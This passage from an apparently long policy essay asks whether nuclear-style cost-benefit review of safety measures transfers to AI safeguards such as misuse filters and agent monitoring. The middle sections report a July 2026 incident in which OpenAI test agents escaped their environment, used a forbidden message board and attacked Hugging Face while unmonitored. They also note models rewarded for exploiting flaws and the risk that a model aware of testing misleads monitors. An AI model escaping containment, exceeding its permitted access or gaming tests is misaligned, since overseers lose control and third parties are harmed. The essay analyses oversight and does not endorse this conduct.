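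Anthropic later relaxed the broad biology filter. It rewrote the rules with expert advice, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous material. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Starting with an overly broad filter was cautious because the early mistakes mostly inconvenienced harmless users.

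Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, released in September, because the model was better at cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Anthropic says its newest cybersecurity filters produce 60% fewer false alarms than before, but this is partly because the company now lets users search for software vulnerabilities. That part of the reduction does not show that the filters have become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

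## What the cases share and whether the practice transfers to AI

The seven cases differ in who did the analysis, who made the final decision, and whether any minimum level of safety applied regardless of cost.

| Case | Measure reviewed | Substitute | Who analysed | Who decided | Minimum exempt from cost? | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Rock Point, 1981–84 | Changes required after Three Mile Island, and a fire rule | A smaller shutdown panel and other cheaper changes; nothing in some cases | Owner, then NRC staff | NRC | Yes | No core damage before the plant closed in 1997 for economic reasons |
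| British railways, 1994–2003 | ATP on the whole network | TPWS | British Rail and Railtrack, with the HSC's endorsement | Government | Yes, but ATP went beyond it | Two crashes killed 38 people before TPWS was in place; TPWS then had a good record |
| South Texas, 2010–17 | Replacement of fibrous insulation | Larger strainers and a risk calculation | Owner | NRC | Yes | The plant keeps the insulation and must watch for extra debris |
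| Filtered vents, 2012–15 | Filters at 31 reactors | Unfiltered vents and, later, added water | NRC staff | NRC commissioners | Yes, but filters went beyond it | The commissioners declined to write the use of water into a rule |
| NRC rules, 2025–26 | Aircraft impact rule; ALARA | Other existing rules; graded dose management | NRC | NRC, under presidential orders | Yes | The aircraft rule lapses in April 2027 unless extended; the ALARA proposal is pending |
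| AI commitments, 2025–26 | Anthropic's pledge to pause; OpenAI's required safeguards | Risk Reports and narrower commitments; safeguards stricter than a competitor's | The companies | The companies | No | Anthropic revised its policy four more times; OpenAI began rewriting its framework |
| Misuse filter, 2025–26 | Anthropic's separate checks on prompts and answers | A probe, then one classifier | Anthropic, with paid attackers | Anthropic | No | One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts; no outside comparison with the old filter |

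The best-supported decisions against a safety measure left a wide margin for error. According to StrategicRisk, ATP would have cost about seven times the £2 million per life saved that the railways might have been willing to pay. At South Texas, replacing the insulation would not have been justified even if the risk estimate had been off by a factor of ten. Nobody can calculate such a margin for the aircraft rule or Anthropic's pledge, because neither the NRC nor Anthropic estimated what the measure was worth.

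### Replacing a measure, declining to add one and removing one

Replacing a safeguard is the easiest of these decisions to support with evidence, because the analyst only has to compare two measures. The Uff-Cullen inquiry could estimate that TPWS would prevent about two-thirds of the deaths from trains passing red signals without knowing exactly how many such deaths there would be. Anthropic could count weaknesses in its old and new filters without knowing how many people want to build weapons. An error in estimating the overall risk affects both sides of the comparison. But the substitute may arrive late, as TPWS did, or miss a kind of failure the original would have caught.

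When a plant's owner declines to add a safety measure, the plant keeps running as before, so its past operation is evidence about the risk, though usually weak evidence. The regulator can still order the measure later. This reasoning works less well for AI because each new model can do more than the last. A company that has run its tests for years without a certain safeguard and had no trouble has learned something about its older models, but declining to add the safeguard for a more capable model may mean accepting a higher risk than before.

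Removing a measure without a substitute is the hardest to justify, because the owner has no experience of running without it. A clean record may mean that the safeguard was unnecessary or that it worked. The good record of TPWS, for example, doesn't justify switching it off. An owner needs another reason, such as evidence that the hazard has shrunk or that another measure does the same job. For the aircraft rule, the NRC relied partly on other measures doing the same job.

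### A minimum that cost cannot lower

When a nuclear plant's owner argues against a costly backfit, the plant already gives adequate protection. If the cost-benefit analysis is wrong, the public loses some extra safety but should still have adequate protection.

AI developers mostly set their own minimum safety standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI companies instead decide for themselves which capabilities should trigger safeguards, and they apply these thresholds differently. The EU's code of practice asks for a safety margin to allow for weak tests and safeguards that attackers bypass, but many companies leave it out. They also tend to judge each risk separately, without setting a limit on total risk.

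A minimum also needs someone to rule on whether a company has fallen below it. At a nuclear plant, the NRC has to make that ruling. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold. After one of its unreleased models helped break into another company's systems in July 2026, two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to have reached that threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's specific questions about the models.

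Governments can set a minimum safety standard for AI without an agreed number. Adequate protection has no agreed number either, and it works because the NRC can enforce its judgement about a particular plant. A government could give an AI regulator the same power, though the regulator's job would be harder at first because there are few detailed rules to judge an AI company against.

### Failure rates that analysts can estimate

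Big Rock Point's analysts could combine the failure records of pumps, valves and generators because they understood how the equipment worked together. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method falls short for modern AI. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and the system may fail in ways that nobody has included in the risk model.

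Wisakanto and colleagues still think a modified PRA is worth doing. Their assessors start with what a system can do, trace how that could lead to harm in society, and record their assumptions. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide. These bands fairly reflect what is known, but a tenfold error was enough to reverse the result in the invented flood-pump example, so such rough estimates often won't settle whether a safeguard is worth its price.

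The prospects for transferring the practice to AI vary with the type of harm. According to Ziosi and colleagues, researchers have built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks by dividing each attack into steps and estimating how much AI helps with each one. They can compare these estimates with attacks already carried out without AI. There is no relevant history for a similar comparison on loss of human control over an AI system.

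Analysts can do much better when an AI system has a narrow task. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), written partly by HSE staff, considers whether a model could replace human inspectors who look for defects in X-ray images of welds. A human inspection costs £350. In a test on 246 images, the model passed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound. The paper assumes that human inspectors never make mistakes, which is unrealistic but makes the comparison as hard as possible for the model.

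They also considered a compromise in which the model checks every image and sends a weld to a human if it suspects a crack or another serious defect. They estimate that, compared with human inspection, this saves about £306 on each sound weld, because a person seldom has to look at it, but costs about £2,090 more on each cracked weld, mainly because of the cracks the model misses. If cracks are the only defect, the compromise is cheaper overall when more than 87.2% of welds are sound.

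This is a real cost-benefit case for replacing an expensive safeguard with AI, but it omits part of the British test. Di Francesco and colleagues choose the option with the lowest expected cost, whereas the ALARP duty favours the safer option unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. If each missed crack counted three times as heavily, about 95% of the welds would have to be sound for the case to hold. The calculation is possible because the researchers could measure the errors, and an average weld failure costs only about £100,000 in their example.

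### How much testing it would take

The evidence needed grows with the size of the possible loss. Take a safeguard that costs $50 million a year. At the monitoring cost OpenAI reported in August 2026, roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, this would cover computing worth $250 million. If the safeguard protects against a loss of $1 trillion, dropping it pays only if the yearly probability of that loss rises by less than

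$$\Delta p = \frac{\$50\text{ million}}{\$1\text{ trillion}} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}.$$

The company could try to show this by running the system without the safeguard and counting failures. If the yearly probability of failure is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trial-years is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below the limit, the company needs enough trials to make a clean record unlikely if $p$ were at the limit:

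$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx \frac{3}{p} = 60{,}000.$$

The table gives the same calculation for other losses. The $33 billion comes from the NRC staff's pessimistic simulation of an accident without a filtered vent. The last row applies the NRC's value of $9 million per life to 8 billion people, which is far beyond the small risks that value was meant for.

| Possible loss | Largest acceptable rise in yearly probability | Trial-years needed with no failures | Trial-years needed if one failure occurs |
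|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 billion | 1 in 20 | 60 | 95 |
| $33 billion | 1 in 660 | 2,000 | 3,100 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 95,000 |
| $72 quadrillion | 1 in 1.4 billion | 4.3 billion | 6.8 billion |

A company could plausibly collect 60 trial-years, but collecting 60,000 would be much harder. Running 60,000 copies of one model for a year would not be enough, because the copies have the same weights and could all fail for the same reason. The trials must also resemble real use, but nobody should run a realistic trial in which a failure could cost $1 trillion. The company therefore has to test in a contained environment, where the model may behave differently.

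A company might reasonably object that 95% confidence is too strict for a business decision. If it instead began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, its average estimate after $n$ trial-years without a failure would be $1/(n+2)$. Bringing that estimate down to the limit would take about 20,000 trial-years, which is a third as many as 95% confidence requires but still out of reach.

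Nuclear plants could not pass such a test either. The 61 American reactors have an average estimated core damage frequency of about 1 in 20,000 a year, and they would have to run for nearly 1,000 years without core damage to confirm it. Engineers avoid this problem by testing the parts. If an accident requires two independent safeguards to fail, each needs a failure rate below about 1 in 141, because 141 × 141 is roughly 20,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 425 trials without a failure for each safeguard, or 850 in total. This requires far less testing, though confidence in the combined result is slightly lower.

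An AI developer could use the same approach with, for example, a filter on the model's answers and a separate monitor on its actions. This would save trials only if the two fail independently. An attacker who gets a disguised request past the filter will keep changing the disguise until the request also gets past the monitor, and a model that recognises when it is being tested could mislead both. The developer would need to test them together against the same attacks, and so run some of the trials it had hoped to avoid.

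The lack of evidence is an equal problem for anyone who wants to add a safeguard. A regulator would usually fail if it had to prove that a $50 million safeguard would lower the yearly probability of disaster by at least 1 in 20,000. The outcome of a review therefore depends largely on who has to prove what, and AI companies mostly decide that for themselves.

### A system that stays the same after the review

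South Texas's calculation holds only while the containment matches the model. The owner can meet this condition because a plant changes slowly, which leaves time to find and correct any difference.

An AI developer can freeze a model's weights, and in that respect a model is easier to keep constant than a plant whose pipes corrode. But the risk can change after a review even if the weights don't, because developers connect models to new tools, users find new tasks for them, and attackers learn. Even the weld inspection model could become less accurate as conditions changed, so Di Francesco and colleagues say its owner must keep monitoring it and may have to change the inspection method.

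Developers also release new models much faster than regulators have reviewed unusual nuclear requests. South Texas waited about seven years for its approval, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5.1 three months after Fable 5. Reviewers could approve a set of limits instead of a particular model, much as South Texas tied its analysis to a tested quantity of debris. For example, they could approve the removal of an AI safeguard only for models that have no internet access and score below a set level on certain tests. This would work well if the limits held, but a capable model might get around them.

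### Attackers, the system itself and the July 2026 incident

Big Rock Point's analysts left sabotage out of their probabilistic risk assessment. An AI developer can't do the same, because much of the danger comes from people who look for the weakest safeguard. A safeguard's failure rate against last year's attacks may not predict its failure rate against next year's, and removing a safeguard may attract attackers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

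The system itself can also look for weaknesses. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, could exploit security flaws. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an AI research institute, investigated independently and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to have, so it would have been a serious mistake to count them as 1,200 independent trials.

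OpenAI had foreseen this general kind of harm, and its framework already set thresholds for models that could carry out cyberattacks. But the company misjudged where the danger was. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. In The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the model that escaped was not being monitored because OpenAI had underestimated it.

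OpenAI had therefore used a judgement about risk to decide where a safeguard was needed, and the judgement was wrong. The company does not say that it limited monitoring to save money, but the incident is directly relevant to decisions to drop a safeguard where it seems to add little, because those decisions depend on the same kind of judgement.

An internal team at OpenAI also saw warning signs about a month before a security alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The team had noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. When the alert came, staff decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner. The signal at Ladbroke Grove had a similar history of warnings. A company can act on near misses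 without a precise failure rate, but someone has to notice that they contradict the risk assessment.

Axios reports that some models received rewards in training after exploiting flaws to complete a task, which could have encouraged them to do it again. The nuclear and railway cases have no close parallel, because equipment such as a valve does not learn to repeat a failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks, although the company had at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. An analysis that covered only the strength of the test environment would have missed this part of the cause.

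OpenAI's best reply is that its safeguards worked when it used them. In a report quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI says that the tendency to compromise other systems can drop more than 100-fold under the settings used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. On this account, the incident resembles the Southall crash, where the train had ATP on board but nobody had switched it on. This is a fair argument for applying existing safeguards more widely, but it gives less reason to think that risk analysis can identify where a company may safely leave them out. Tests on a known incident may also overstate how well the safeguards would catch a new one.

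### A loss with a limit

In the flood example, one accident cost $15.2 billion. Real nuclear accidents can cost far more, but analysts can describe the land and population at risk. They cannot set similar bounds on the worst AI risks. In the last row of the testing table, the break-even probability is 1 in 1.4 billion a year, and no analyst could say confidently whether the true probability was above or below that. An analyst could therefore justify almost any safeguard by accepting the loss assumed in that row, or justify dropping many safeguards by rejecting it as speculation.

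Most AI harms, such as a failed weld or a fraudulent email, cause limited losses, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can deal with them. But a single safeguard, such as the monitoring of AI agents, may protect against both small and enormous losses. An analyst who counts only the measurable losses will undervalue the safeguard, as the NRC's staff feared would happen with filtered vents.

The company also stands to lose less than society does. If a developer could pay at most $50 billion in damages before going bankrupt, it would benefit from dropping the $50 million safeguard as long as the added yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000. For society, which would lose $1 trillion, the limit is 1 in 20,000. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on the nuclear industry's liability arrangements partly because damage from AI failures could also exceed what ordinary compensation can cover. Better liability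 rules could narrow the gap, but they can't make a company pay more than it has.

### An independent reviewer

South Texas abandoned its first model because the NRC objected to it, and the HSC checked British Rail's report before ministers acted on it. In both cases the reviewer could examine the analysis before the decision and would not receive the money saved.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders. In July 2026, OpenAI also dissolved the team responsible for its framework, according to The Next Web, which the company has described as streamlining. Ziosi and colleagues identify two obstacles to outside review. Reviewers need detailed access to a model, which developers worry could expose their secrets, and reviewers may become dependent on the companies they assess. Even less is known about how companies decide to use new models internally, and the July incident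 began during internal use.

Outside reviewers can correct the public account of an incident. Before METR's investigation, that account suggested that only one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. But METR investigated after the attack, and a review meant to justify dropping a safeguard has to happen before the safeguard is dropped. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes stronger arrangements for a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. A team separate from the people managing the risk would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. A board with legal authority from Congress could refuse to let training continue. Private companies could adopt the separate team now, but only a government could give outsiders a binding veto.

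Nuclear regulation also shows how a good reviewer can weaken. The NRC has been losing experienced staff and changing its rules under presidential orders, so creating an AI regulator would not guarantee that review stays independent.

### Time to reverse the decision

A company that wrongly drops a safeguard needs to notice the mistake and restore the safeguard before serious harm occurs. This was possible in most of the nuclear cases because the dangerous events were rare. If South Texas had discovered an error in its analysis, it would probably have had years to replace the insulation before a large pipe broke.

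Some AI safeguards are even easier to restore. Anthropic retrained one of its filters within weeks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a long-running model that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Its new monitoring system for agents is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

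Some mistakes are permanent. If someone steals a model's weights and publishes them, the company cannot recover them by improving its security afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of AI more powerful than people would also be irreversible, so developers may not be able to learn from their mistakes as engineers usually do. A safeguard's cost is therefore a poor guide to whether a company can experiment with it. A company can try a cheaper misuse filter on a model it hosts and then put the old one back, but it cannot do the same with the security that protects the weights.

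The July incident also shows that having time is not enough. OpenAI had weeks between the first warning signs and the break-in but did not use them.

### The dispute over nuclear methods for AI

*Catastrophic Liability* calls civil nuclear power the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. It reports critics' objections to the comparison, including that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies lead its development. Experts also disagree more about AI's risks than about nuclear risks, and AI is changing quickly and unpredictably.

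Many of these objections concern nuclear weapons and arms-control treaties, so they have less force against borrowing a method from power plants. For example, an AI project is easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, but this hardly affects whether a company can calculate the value of its own filter. The speed of change and the disagreement about risk are more serious because they undermine the estimates the calculation needs. The more damaging technical criticism comes from Wisakanto and colleagues, who want to adapt PRA but explain why component failure rates will not work.

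Hatz's defence of the analogy does not require the two fields to be alike, because it is also useful to learn from nuclear policies that failed, or to learn that a successful one would fail for AI. One study in the review models races to develop a technology and finds that spending on safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. A cheaper safeguard could have the same effect if a company used it to justify a faster release, and a cost-benefit analysis that assumed a fixed release date would miss this.

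Safety cases have caused a similar disagreement. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. AI researchers have borrowed the idea, but their safety cases often argue that a model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues say this would be insufficient in any other safety-critical industry. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards before training and keep updating the safety case until they retire the system.

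The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that safety cases are useful at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because having to argue that a system is safe harms their thinking. Safety engineers recognise this danger and use the term "paper safety" for a document that merely approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

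Their reply is convincing for industries whose engineers can explain why a design works. Developers of advanced AI understand much less about why their systems work, so they have to rely more on tests, and tests alone can establish little about very rare disasters because so many trials are needed. Greenblatt's worry is also strongest when a company wants to drop an expensive safeguard, since the people writing the safety case then have a financial reason to conclude that dropping it is safe.
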